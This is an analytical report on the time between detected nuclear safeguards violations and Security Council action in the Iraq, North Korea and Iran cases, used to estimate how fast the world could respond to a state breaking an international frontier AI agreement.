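# Time from a detected violation to Security Council action, compared with how fast an AI agreement could be broken

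## What happens between a detected violation and a Security Council decision?

The United Nations Charter gives the fifteen-member Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security. The Council is also the last step in enforcing several treaties against weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors check whether states comply, a governing body of member states judges the evidence, and in serious cases that body reports the violator to the Council. The Council can then impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise the use of force.

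Diplomats designed this procedure for nuclear weapons. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because an international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) would need a way to respond to violations. Such an agreement might forbid states to train or release models above a certain limit. If a state broke it, other governments would have to notice, establish the facts and respond before that state had the forbidden system. The nuclear and chemical cases are the best record of how long those stages take, although AI may differ from both in important ways.

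### From an anomaly to a finding

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has by far the longest experience of handling detected violations. Its safeguards use inspections and material accounting to verify that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. By 2015 its staff had reported eight states to its governing body for violations. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, judged that this gave the Agency more practice with such cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined.

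Article XII.C of the Agency's founding Statute sets out almost the whole procedure. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who "thereupon" transmits the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and "shall report" the matter to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the problem within "a reasonable time", the Board may cut off Agency assistance and ask for the return of materials. The Agency may also suspend the state's membership rights.

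In practice the process has more steps. As Findlay describes it, an inspector who finds a mismatch first raises it on the spot with the plant operator or a state official. If that fails, the matter goes up through a section head and a division director to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, whose department asks the state for explanations or further access. At each level, staff must decide whether the problem is serious enough to pass on. The first mismatch in North Korea was 60 grams of nuclear material, below the 100 grams at which a "discrepancy" technically begins, and the safeguards staff debated for some time before they told the Director General. The Director General may then summon the ambassador, write to a minister or travel to the capital. This patience is reasonable because most anomalies have technical causes, such as broken equipment, and a quiet correction spares the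 state and the Agency embarrassment. But these steps all take time before the Board receives a report.

The Agency's full membership elects 22 of the Board's 35 member governments, and the outgoing Board designates the other 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology. A state under suspicion can be on the Board, as Iraq was in 1991. A finding of non-compliance, the Board's formal decision that a state has broken its obligations, appears to need only a simple majority. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, as amended to 1989, list the matters that need a two-thirds majority, such as the budget and the appointment of the Director General. The Board may add to that list, but non-compliance is not on it. Two-thirds of the governors must be present, and abstentions do not count as votes. In September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Council by 23 to three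 with eight abstentions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), so only 26 votes counted.

The Board usually tries for consensus first, but this has become harder. In Findlay's tally of votes, support for findings of non-compliance fell steadily from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011.

Non-compliance has no agreed definition, which is part of the difficulty. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds this surprising because the Board had by then reported six states for it. Carlson takes the term to mean a material breach, the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state without proof of a weapon if inspectors cannot confirm that all the material subject to safeguards has stayed out of weapons. Carlson adds that the evidence must also make diversion more likely than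 not, and that the state must have had a chance to explain itself.

The safeguards agreements also have "may" where the Statute has "shall". Carlson concludes from the negotiating history that the drafters wanted the Board to be able to act even without a definitive finding. Findlay reads the same wording as a move away from automatic reporting. Governments have tended to treat a formal finding of "non-compliance" as the step that commits them to the Council, so they have sometimes avoided the term. Mutalov (2025) recounts in *UN Security Council’s Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* that the Board censured North Korea in February 1993 without using it, so as not to escalate the dispute. In 2003 the Agency's staff decided that they need not use the term in their reports either, and left the judgement to the Board.

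Specialists disagree about whether this looseness is a fault. Findlay thinks nobody can make the process "machine-like and automatic", because many cases are ambiguous and a careful definition would only move the argument elsewhere. Goldschmidt (2018), who headed the safeguards department in 2003 when the Board declined to find Iran in non-compliance, argues in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that the Agency should refer every case without undue delay, if necessary "for information purposes only" where the state is cooperating. Flexibility worked well with South Korea and Egypt, which broke their agreements in ways the Board could settle after a single written report, but it works badly with a government that is hiding a programme and gains from every month of discussion.

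Findlay concludes that none of the cases up to 2015 followed the path in the Statute. The Iraqi case began with Iraq's defeat in war and a Security Council resolution, before the Agency had verified anything. In the Romanian case, the Director General made only an oral report, on a matter already settled. The Agency had no precedents and little written guidance, so its staff and the Board improvised the procedure.

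### From the governing body to the Council

Diplomats usually speak of "referring" a case to the Council. The IAEA Statute uses "report", which Findlay prefers because the Board remains involved in the case afterward. Below, "referral" means the treaty body's formal report of a case to the Council. The IAEA also has a second route. Article III.B.4 of its Statute requires it to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence, and Findlay thinks this could be used when suspicion is strong but the evidence is incomplete.

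Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a similar arrangement. The conference of member states may restrict a violator's rights or recommend collective measures, and "in cases of particular gravity" it must bring the issue to the Council and the General Assembly. The conference first used its power to recommend collective measures in November 2023, against Syria (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons [OPCW], 2023).

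A case can also reach the Council without going through a treaty body. Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any member state bring a dispute or dangerous situation to the Council's attention, and Security Council Report's *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) describes this as the most common route. The Secretary-General and the General Assembly can do the same under other articles.

These general routes matter for AI because, as of December 2026, no international AI body appears to have the power to refer a case to the Council. Such a body would need a source of evidence, an organ to judge it and a clause linking that organ to the Council, and no frontier AI agreement in force seems to have all three. An AI case today would therefore most likely begin with a government's letter under Article 35. The Council could act on the letter without any change to the Charter, because what counts as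 a threat to the peace is a political judgement, and the Council has already included terrorism, pandemics and the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. However, its members would have to judge one government's accusation without an impartial body's finding.

Once a case arrives, the Council's members decide whether to put it on the agenda, normally without a vote. If a member objects, they hold a procedural vote, which needs nine votes out of fifteen to pass. The veto does not apply to procedural votes, so a single permanent member cannot keep a violation off the agenda. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, counted 32 procedural votes on all kinds of questions in that period and found that they were becoming more frequent.

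Next, one member, the "penholder", drafts the text and leads the negotiation. On most subjects the penholder has been France, the United Kingdom or the United States. According to the handbook's description of the practice in 2019, these three first agreed among themselves, then negotiated with China and Russia, and showed the draft to the ten elected members only afterwards, often close to the vote. Much of the decision is therefore made in private. If a permanent member signals that it will vote against the draft, the sponsors may never table it. Diplomats call this a hidden veto, and it usually leaves no trace in the public record.

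Article 27 of the UN Charter requires substantive decisions to have nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. A permanent member that had broken an agreement could therefore veto sanctions against itself.

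### What the Council can adopt

The mildest formal response is a presidential statement, a text that all members agree on and the Council's president reads out. It imposes no sanctions and binds nobody. A resolution is more formal but may have no more legal force, depending largely on the verb that opens each paragraph. When the Council "decides" something, states must carry it out, while "calls upon" and "urges" usually signal a recommendation. One resolution can contain both binding decisions and recommendations.

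The Security Council usually adopts binding measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then order sanctions under Article 41 or authorise military force under Article 42.

It is not always clear whether a resolution is binding. The International Court of Justice held in 1971 that this depends on the resolution's wording, the debate that led to it and the Charter articles it invokes. Some governments consider every resolution binding, while the United States recognises only those that use "decides" or an equivalent. For example, Russia and China insisted on leaving Chapter VII out of Resolution 1695 of July 2006, on North Korean missiles, but Mutalov reports that several governments and legal scholars have treated the resolution as binding.

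The Board can ask a state to stop enriching uranium, but as Goldschmidt points out, the request becomes legally binding only if the Council adopts it.

### Which steps have a legal deadline

The time limits below come from the Agency's Statute, safeguards agreements and Board rules, and from the Council's rules and customs. The sources for the Council's agenda and meetings are the website that accompanies the manual The Procedure of the UN Security Council and a United Nations review of the Council's practice.

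| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Inspectors and staff question the state | None |
| Director General reports to the Board | "Thereupon", with no number of days |
| State gives the Board its explanation | "Every reasonable opportunity", with no number of days |
| Board meets | 72 hours' notice, which the chair may waive in exceptional circumstances |
| Board votes on a finding | None |
| Board reports the case to the Council | "Shall report", with no date |
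| Council meets on the case | Agenda three days ahead, or together with the notice of meeting if urgent; at most 14 days between Council meetings |
| Council negotiates a text and votes | None; by custom, at least 24 hours between final draft and vote |

The few fixed periods are short, and most are minimum notice periods. The law permits a response within a working week. If the Director General reported on a Monday, the Board could meet on Thursday and the Council could vote on Friday, provided its members had a text ready. One possible obstacle is a Board rule requiring reports prepared for the United Nations to circulate 45 days before the meeting that considers them. It is unclear whether that rule covers an urgent report of non-compliance, and the Board can suspend its rules by a two-thirds vote. A failed Board vote would cause a longer delay, because the Board may not reconsider a rejected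 proposal for four months unless two-thirds of those voting agree.

No one is required to move that fast. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides Article XII.C into numbered steps and treats the last three as ones the Board can take together or one after another. In April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and promptly reported it. It found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but voted to report it only on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months later (The Express Tribune, 2026; IntelliNews). The Board could do either because the duty to report has no deadline. The Council is free not to vote, and for some years it took no action on the North Korean case. A rare exception to this freedom was snapback, a rule in Resolution 2231 (2015) that restored UN sanctions on Iran after 30 days unless the Council voted to stop it.

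### How to count the delay

Cases can be compared using four time intervals. The first is the detection delay, which runs from the start of a violation until inspectors or governments have evidence of it. The other three make up the response delay, which runs from that evidence to the Security Council's first binding measure. They are the time from evidence to a finding, from the finding to a referral to the Council, and from the referral to the measure.

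The other two describe the violator's progress. Breakout means leaving the limits of an agreement, openly or in secret, in order to obtain what it forbids. The breakout time is the time from the first breach until the violator has the forbidden capability. The idea is familiar from nuclear diplomacy: the main aim of the 2015 agreement with Iran, in Goldschmidt's summary, was to keep the country at least a year away from a weapon. What is left for a response is the remaining time:

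remaining time = breakout time − detection delay

In a hypothetical case, a state secretly begins a forbidden training run, the continuous computation on many chips that produces an AI model. The run takes 200 days, and other governments obtain evidence of it on day 120, so the detection delay is 120 days and the remaining time is 80. A treaty body then takes 40 days to reach a finding and ten more to refer the case to the Council, which takes another 60 to adopt sanctions. The response delay is 110 days, so the Council adopts sanctions on day 230, a month after the state has its model. If the governments had obtained the evidence on day 60, the same response would have led to sanctions on day 170, 30 days before the run ended. The sanctions would still help only if they changed the state's conduct within those 30 days.

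The measured delay depends heavily on which events mark its start and end. Inspectors discovered Iran's undeclared nuclear material in February 2003, the Board reported the case to the Security Council in early 2006, and by Goldschmidt's account the first binding resolution came in December 2006. That is nearly four years from the discovery and less than one from the referral. Sources also differ on the date of the finding. Carlson lists Iran under 2006, while Findlay's record of the Board's votes gives 2005.

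In the case histories that follow, response time runs from when inspectors or governments first had evidence of the violation to the first binding measure. Each history also gives separate dates for the finding and the referral. Counting from the referral would leave out the months or years in which governments argued over whether to refer the case, while counting from the first suspicion would include time when nobody could yet have justified a response. Some dates are estimates, because intelligence services may have known of a violation well before anyone published the evidence. The choice of end point makes an even larger difference. After the Board's finding on North Korea in April 1993, the Council issued a presidential statement within a week and a non-binding resolution within six weeks, but it did not impose sanctions until more than thirteen years later.

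## How long did it take with Iraq and North Korea?

The Board of Governors reported Iraq to the Security Council in July 1991 and North Korea in April 1993. The Council passed a new binding resolution on Iraq within seven weeks of the clearest evidence against it. It first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country tested a nuclear weapon and more than fourteen years after inspectors began to find gaps in its nuclear declaration. In both cases the Board made its finding and referred the case in a single resolution, so most of the difference in timing arose in the Council.

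### Iraq, 1991

Iraq belonged to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information about it.

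Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, dates Iraq's decision to enrich uranium to late 1981, a few months after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that a bomb needs. Before the program was detected, Iraq had tried at least five enrichment methods, spent more than $1 billion and formally decided in 1988 to build a weapon. If the violation began with the 1981 decision, it went undetected for about nine and a half years.

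Allied bombing stopped most of Iraq's nuclear work in January 1991, before inspectors had found the programme. The UN Security Council had already imposed broad sanctions after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. On 3 April 1991 it set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687* (1991), adopted under Chapter VII by twelve votes to one with two abstentions. Iraq had 15 days to declare all its nuclear material and facilities that could be used for weapons. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, had 45 days to submit a plan for destroying or removing them. The ban on Iraqi exports would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had met all the disarmament demands. The deadlines and the penalty were therefore in place before the inspections began.

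The dates below come from a chronology that Blix gave the Agency's members that September, the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991).

| Date in 1991 | Event | Days since Resolution 687 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Council adopts Resolution 687 | 0 |
| 18 April | Iraq declares that it has nothing covered by the resolution | 15 |
| 14 May | First inspection begins | 41 |
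| 28 June | Iraq keeps inspectors from suspect equipment | 86 |
| 7 July | Iraq declares a large secret enrichment programme | 95 |
| 18 July | Board finds non-compliance and refers the case | 106 |
| 15 August | Council adopts Resolution 707 | 134 |

The first team found Tuwaitha in ruins. Iraqi staff helped it find the declared nuclear fuel, some of which they had buried in farmland during the bombing. The buildings elsewhere on the site were empty, and there were signs that someone had damaged some of them further after the bombing to hide evidence. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for the transformer factory Iraq claimed to have run there.

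Just after the team left on 22 May, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes in a magnetic field. The second team went looking for them but was refused entry to one military camp. When it got in three days later, the equipment had gone. The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards held them at the gate, two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

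On 29 June, one day after Iraq blocked the inspectors, a Security Council delegation that included Blix arrived in Iraq to demand access. It left without a satisfactory answer, but on 7 July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. According to Thorne, Iraq also disclosed in its new declaration nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

Eleven days later the Board made its finding, by 31 votes to one with three abstentions. (Findlay gives the date as 15 July, but it is 18 July in the Board's own documents.) The IAEA's copy of the draft shows that the UN Security Council's five permanent members submitted it jointly, and one paragraph of it reported the case to the Council. Twenty-eight days after the vote, the Council adopted *Resolution 707* (1991), condemning Iraq's violations and ordering it to halt all nuclear activities except the use of isotopes in medicine,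 agriculture and industry.

The Council therefore took 48 days to respond if the evidence dates from 28 June, or about twelve weeks if it dates from the photographs of late May. Both figures overstate the Council's speed, because Iraq was under full sanctions throughout. The Council was tightening an existing regime, so the delay does not measure how long it would have needed to create one.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War was probably the most important of several reasons for this speed. In September 1991 Canada's governor told the IAEA Board that the consensus in the Council resulted essentially from Iraq's role as the aggressor in that war, and warned that "such a situation might not prevail in any future violation", according to the IAEA's record of the debate. Iraq had no protector among the permanent members, and its troops had just lost to a coalition that included three of those members.

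The existing mandate also saved time. The Council did not have to debate whether Iraq's nuclear work threatened the peace, because it had settled that in April. It also did not need to wait for the Board. Findlay explains that the Council gave the task to Blix personally, partly because the United States feared that Iraq, then a Board member, would obstruct decisions there. The Board still made a finding, and the Soviet governor later said that the Council had based one of the central paragraphs of Resolution 707 on it.

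Finally, the inspectors worked for the Council. Their team reported directly to Blix, bypassing the safeguards department and its levels of review, and Blix sent the team's raw reports to the Council. In August, the fourth inspection found that Iraq had secretly separated plutonium, the other main bomb material. Some thought even Blix was too slow, and Robert Gallucci, deputy head of the UN commission that handled Iraq's other weapons, told the Council about the plutonium without waiting for Blix's approval.

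Iraq gained little from the delay. It moved its equipment, buried it in the desert and tried to blow some of it up. Albright reports that Iraq is also believed to have tried to rebuild part of the programme after the war, until inspections in May 1991 stopped it.

Iraq was more successful at hiding how close it had come to a bomb. In August 1990 its leadership ordered a crash programme to build one within six months from highly enriched uranium fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The bombing ended that effort, but inspectors later judged that Iraq could have finished a device by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems. They learned of the plan only after the head of Iraq's weapons industry defected in August 1995, five years after the order. In peacetime a routine inspection would probably have revealed the missing fuel within about six months, but Iraq planned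 to build the weapon in the same period, so there could have been almost no time between detection and a finished weapon.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992, almost five years late. Governments already suspected that the country was using the delay to hide something, so the IAEA was alert from the start.

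North Korea submitted its declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and the first inspection ran from 25 May to 7 June. North Korea had admitted separating a small amount of plutonium, but when the Agency analysed samples of it, the dates did not match the declaration. Findlay notes that North Korea had not declared at least one earlier round of separation. The evidence therefore dates from the summer of 1992, but the Agency was not confident of it until early 1993.

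For most of that time the Agency tried persuasion. Blix met the North Korean minister for nuclear industry and telephoned the chief inspector at the Yongbyon nuclear complex with instructions to ask North Korea to declare two suspected waste sites. In December he asked for "visits" to the sites, avoiding the more provocative term "special inspection". The Agency gave North Korea the benefit of the doubt because an isolated government might have misunderstood the rules.

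On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested access to the two sites and to further information, according to the Agency's report to the Council. North Korea refused. At a closed meeting on 22 February, the Board saw American satellite images of a trench running from the plutonium laboratory to an underground waste tank. It was the first time a government had shared such intelligence with the Board. Three days later the Board unanimously called for access, and 15 days after that, on 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

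The treaty requires three months' notice, so North Korea's withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. The Board found North Korea in non-compliance well before then, on 1 April, the day after Blix submitted his report and 51 days after the request for access. The vote was 28 to two, with China and Libya against and four abstentions. Blix sent the case to New York on 6 April, and on 8 April the Council adopted a presidential statement that expressed concern and encouraged the Agency to continue its efforts.

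The Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May, 40 days after the finding and 32 days before the withdrawal was due to take effect. That was only 12 days longer than it took in the Iraqi case, but the resolution was far weaker. Because of Chinese opposition, it was non-binding and only "called upon" North Korea to return to compliance. North Korea suspended its withdrawal the day before the deadline, after talks with the United States had opened. The resolution may have helped, but the timing suggests that the prospect of a deal mattered more.

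Over the following year, North Korea kept the waste sites closed. In a statement of 31 March 1994, the Council urged it to accept further inspections. North Korea's *Memorandum dated 20 April 1994 of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1994) rejected this as "unreasonable". That spring North Korea unloaded the fuel from its Yongbyon reactor in a way that frustrated verification. The fuel was the best physical record of how long the reactor had run and how much plutonium it could have made, so unloading it this way left North Korea's nuclear past permanently uncertain. On 10 June the Board found that North Korea was widening its non-compliance and cut off most technical assistance. Three days later North Korea left the Agency.

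The United States and North Korea ended the standoff with a bilateral deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium facilities, and the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations. The Agency kept inspectors in the country continuously from 1994 to monitor the freeze. The Council imposed its first sanctions 4,944 days after the finding of April 1993, but for about eight of those thirteen and a half years North Korea's known route to a bomb was closed. On the evidence available, the most effective response to the violation was this bilateral deal rather than any action by the Council.

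It was also incomplete. The Agency never resolved its original questions about the plutonium. Goldschmidt blames vague drafting, which let North Korea refuse measures such as sampling. In the late 1990s the country also began secretly enriching uranium, and the inspectors at the frozen plants had no way to detect it.

### North Korea, 2002–06

In October 2002 the United States announced that a North Korean official had admitted to the enrichment programme. The Agreed Framework collapsed, and in December North Korea told the inspectors to leave. In early January the Board gave it one more chance to comply. On 10 January North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served 89 days of its notice in 1993. Most legal experts rejected this argument.

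At an emergency meeting on 12 February, the Board declared North Korea in further non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The Agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" left the Agency no other choice, according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003). The resolution also stressed the members' "desire for a peaceful resolution" and their support for diplomacy, so the referral was hardly a call for immediate sanctions.

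| Date | Event | Days from referral |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT | −33 |
| 12 February 2003 | Board finds further non-compliance and refers the case | 0 |
| August 2003 | Six-Party Talks begin | about 180 |
| 19 September 2005 | North Korea agrees to give up its nuclear programmes | 950 |
| 15 July 2006 | Council adopts Resolution 1695 | 1,249 |
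| 9 October 2006 | North Korea tests a nuclear weapon | 1,335 |
| 14 October 2006 | Council adopts Resolution 1718, with sanctions | 1,340 |

Accounts of what the Council did in 2003 conflict. Mutalov describes a presidential statement in which the Council expressed concern and promised to follow developments, but cites no document. Findlay writes that the Council called on North Korea to "remedy urgently" its non-compliance. Those words are in the Board's resolution of 12 February, so Findlay may have attributed the Board's demand to the Council. The Council's president may only have spoken to the press after a private meeting, which would carry less weight than a presidential statement. The Council adopted no resolution on North Korea in 2003, 2004 or 2005.

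Mutalov argues that the Council held back from sanctions to leave room for negotiation. In August 2003 China began to host the Six-Party Talks, which brought together the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. Three of the Council's five permanent members were therefore negotiating directly with North Korea. A vote on sanctions might have led North Korea to quit the talks, and passing them would have required the consent of China, which was chairing the talks. The approach seemed to have worked in September 2005, when North Korea agreed to abandon its nuclear programmes and return to the NPT in exchange for energy aid, economic cooperation and an American promise not to attack. But the six governments had different priorities, and little came of the agreement.

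The talks cannot explain the whole delay, because they began six months after the referral. Goldschmidt puts most of the blame on China. Its government feared that harsh sanctions could bring down the North Korean regime, send hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border and lead to a united Korea allied with the United States. China's opposition probably ruled out early sanctions, and the talks then gave the other members a reason not to push for them.

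The Council finally acted after a series of missile launches. Japan, then an elected member, brought the launches to the Council in July 2006, and the Council adopted Resolution 1695 that month. In it, the Council demanded that North Korea end its ballistic missile activities and urged governments to be careful in their trade with the country, but it imposed no sanctions of the usual kind. Some governments and lawyers consider the resolution binding, which would make the delay from referral to binding measure 1,249 days instead of 1,340. But the shorter figure would be a misleading measure of the response to the referral, because the Council was reacting to the missiles.

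In early October North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. The Council warned against it in a presidential statement on 6 October, and the test took place three days later. Five days after the test, the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed an arms embargo, a ban on luxury goods, and asset freezes and travel bans for people involved in the nuclear programme. The resolution also required North Korea to accept the terms of a safeguards agreement again, almost four years after the inspectors had left.

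In those years, North Korea had gone from a frozen plutonium programme under constant supervision to a nuclear explosion. Because it broke out openly, the detection delay for the plutonium programme was practically zero, and nearly all of the breakout time was available for a response. The test came 1,368 days after the announced withdrawal, although North Korea must have had a device somewhat earlier. The Board used 33 of those days. The Council imposed no sanctions in the remaining 1,335, more than 27 times the 48 days it had needed to act on Iraq.

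It is harder to know whether sanctions in 2003 would have stopped the test. Goldschmidt considers the 2006 sanctions "much too mild" and far too late to change North Korea's course. But the country later tested more weapons under much stricter sanctions, so an earlier resolution might have failed too, unless China had been willing to enforce it.

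## How long did it take with Iran?

The Security Council took up Iran's nuclear programme several months before North Korea tested its bomb. It adopted its first binding resolution on Iran on 31 July 2006, almost three and a half years after inspectors first visited Iran's secret nuclear sites, and imposed sanctions that December. The Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance a second time on 12 June 2025 and referred the case to the Council 454 days later. By 7 December 2026 the Council had adopted no measure in response to that referral. Both times the Board delayed the referral after finding non-compliance and used the interval to bargain with Iran. It had not separated the two steps with Iraq or North Korea.

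### From the revelation to sanctions, 2002–06

The case became public in August 2002, when an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the Agency. Some of its information later proved correct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), former American officials have said that the United States already knew of at least part of this work. Inspectors visited the sites in February 2003. The detection delay was very long. The US State Department wrote in 2005 that Iran had hidden its nuclear efforts for nearly 20 years.

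February 2003 is a better date for evidence of a violation than August 2002, the usual starting date for the case. Inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear material in February 2003, which was clearly a breach. An unfinished enrichment plant was suspicious but probably not yet a breach in 2002, because the rules that then applied to Iran required it to give the Agency design information only 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant.

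ElBaradei set out the breaches in three reports that year. In June he told the Board that Iran had imported and processed natural uranium without declaring the material or the processing sites. By November the list also included centrifuge tests with uranium gas, laser enrichment experiments, and the separation of plutonium from uranium Iran had irradiated in a research reactor. He also reported that Iran had repeatedly obstructed the inspectors by concealing its work.

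In September 2003 the Board called on Iran to suspend enrichment and accept an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The following month Iran promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would do both and cooperate fully with the investigation. The Board made no finding and, because of that promise, decided not to report Iran to the Council.

Iran kept only part of the bargain. It signed the protocol in December 2003 and applied it without ever ratifying it, but continued some enrichment-related work. The three European governments negotiated a more detailed suspension in November 2004. That agreement broke down in August 2005, when Iran, under its new president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, resumed uranium conversion, the chemical step that prepares uranium for enrichment.

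On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The main evidence was the breaches described in ElBaradei's report of November 2003, which the Board had held for 22 months. ElBaradei had since reported that Iran had taken steps to correct the breaches. The Board also declared that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence, but did not refer it, preferring to give Iran more time. In January 2006 Iran announced that it would resume research on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at its Natanz site. The Board referred the case to the Council on 4 February.

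| Date | Event | Months from evidence (February 2003) | Days from finding | Days from referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Board finds non-compliance | 31 | 0 | −133 |
| 4 February 2006 | Board refers the case | 36 | 133 | 0 |
| 29 March 2006 | Council issues a presidential statement | 37 | 186 | 53 |
| 31 July 2006 | Council adopts Resolution 1696 | 41 | 310 | 177 |
| 23 December 2006 | Council adopts Resolution 1737, with sanctions | 46 | 455 | 322 |

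The Council increased the pressure in stages. In its presidential statement, it called on Iran to take the steps the Board wanted. Resolution 1696, adopted under Article 40 of the UN Charter (provisional measures), made the suspension of enrichment compulsory but attached no penalty. When Iran did not comply, the Council adopted Resolution 1737 under Article 41. This resolution restricted nuclear and missile-related trade with Iran, froze the assets of people and organisations involved, and extended the compulsory suspension to Iran's heavy-water projects, including a reactor whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium suitable for weapons.

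Goldschmidt counts Resolution 1737 as the first binding resolution, but the Congressional Research Service gives that place to Resolution 1696. The second view fits the law better, because the Council invoked Chapter VII in July precisely to make the suspension mandatory. The response delay was then about 1,250 days from the evidence, and the first sanctions came after about 1,400. Counting from the press conference of August 2002 adds roughly six months to both. (Carlson's date of 2006 for the finding appears to be the year of the referral.)

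The first binding measure on Iran took 41 months, and 36 of those went by before the case reached the Council. The Council then moved fairly quickly, adopting six resolutions between 2006 and 2010 without a veto from Russia or China. With North Korea, the Board had acted within weeks but the Council had held back for years.

### What the delay bought

The European governments could cite real gains from their patience. Iran held back much of its enrichment programme for about two years, and the Agency learned a great deal from the information Iran provided after October 2003. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran's military had worked on nuclear weapons until the autumn of 2003 and then stopped. The timing suggests that outside pressure contributed to the halt, although the American invasion of Iraq in spring 2003 may have mattered as much as the threat of referral.

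The threat of referral also lost some of its force once the Board carried it out. Two days after the referral, Iran announced that it would stop applying the additional protocol. In March 2007 it stopped giving the Agency early notice of new facilities, and it did not tell the Agency about a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, until September 2009. Iran ignored most of the Council's demands. If referral in 2003 had produced the same reaction, inspectors would have lost their wider access before learning much from it.

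Goldschmidt thinks the Board should have referred the case to the Security Council at once. He recommends a report for information when a state is cooperating. In 2003, such a report would have satisfied the Statute without forcing anyone to impose sanctions, and the Europeans could have gone on negotiating. The suspension they obtained was voluntary, so Iran broke no legal obligation when it resumed conversion. Only the Council could have made the suspension legally binding.

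His argument is stronger on the law than on the likely effect. Iran went on enriching after the Council made the suspension binding in 2006, so a binding demand in 2003 might not have stopped it either. But a report for information would have had little downside, and it might have saved some of the 177 days between the referral and Resolution 1696, because the Council would already have known the case when the suspension collapsed.

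The delay before August 2005 did less harm than such a long delay could have, because Iran had partly suspended enrichment. As during North Korea's freeze after 1994, governments had time to argue while the violator was making little progress. The equivalent for an AI agreement would be a halt to the forbidden training run while the Council deliberated, and it would need closer monitoring than Iran's suspension had.

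### Towards a second finding, 2019–25

The first episode ended with the 2015 nuclear agreement. The Board closed its consideration of Iran's past weapons-related work that December, and the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran lapsed a month later. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its enrichment limits in July 2019. But the Board's second finding concerned a separate problem.

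From November 2019 the Agency reported that inspectors had detected processed uranium at places Iran had never declared. It eventually concluded that three sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had stored leftover nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from that programme at one of them, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018, then moved it to an unknown place.

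The Board adopted five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate, without making a formal finding. Iran sometimes did enough to suggest that a few more months might help. In March 2023 it agreed with the Agency to work on the open questions, and it soon gave a possible explanation for the uranium at one location, which the Agency accepted as settling the matter there. By November that effort had stalled. In February 2024 Iran corrected its accounts for some uranium that did not match its declarations, but it withdrew the correction in October. It also said the Agency was relying on false documents from Israel and that saboteurs might have planted the uranium traces.

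In November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive assessment. He delivered it on 31 May 2025, and 12 days later the Board found Iran in non-compliance. According to the German broadcaster DW, Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed the resolution, 11 governments abstained and two did not vote, which leaves 19 in favour.

By then, the evidence of undeclared material was more than five and a half years old. But the Board's finding, recorded in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned Iran's failure to cooperate "since 2019", which the Agency could observe as it happened. The Board spent most of that time deciding how long to tolerate Iran's lack of cooperation.

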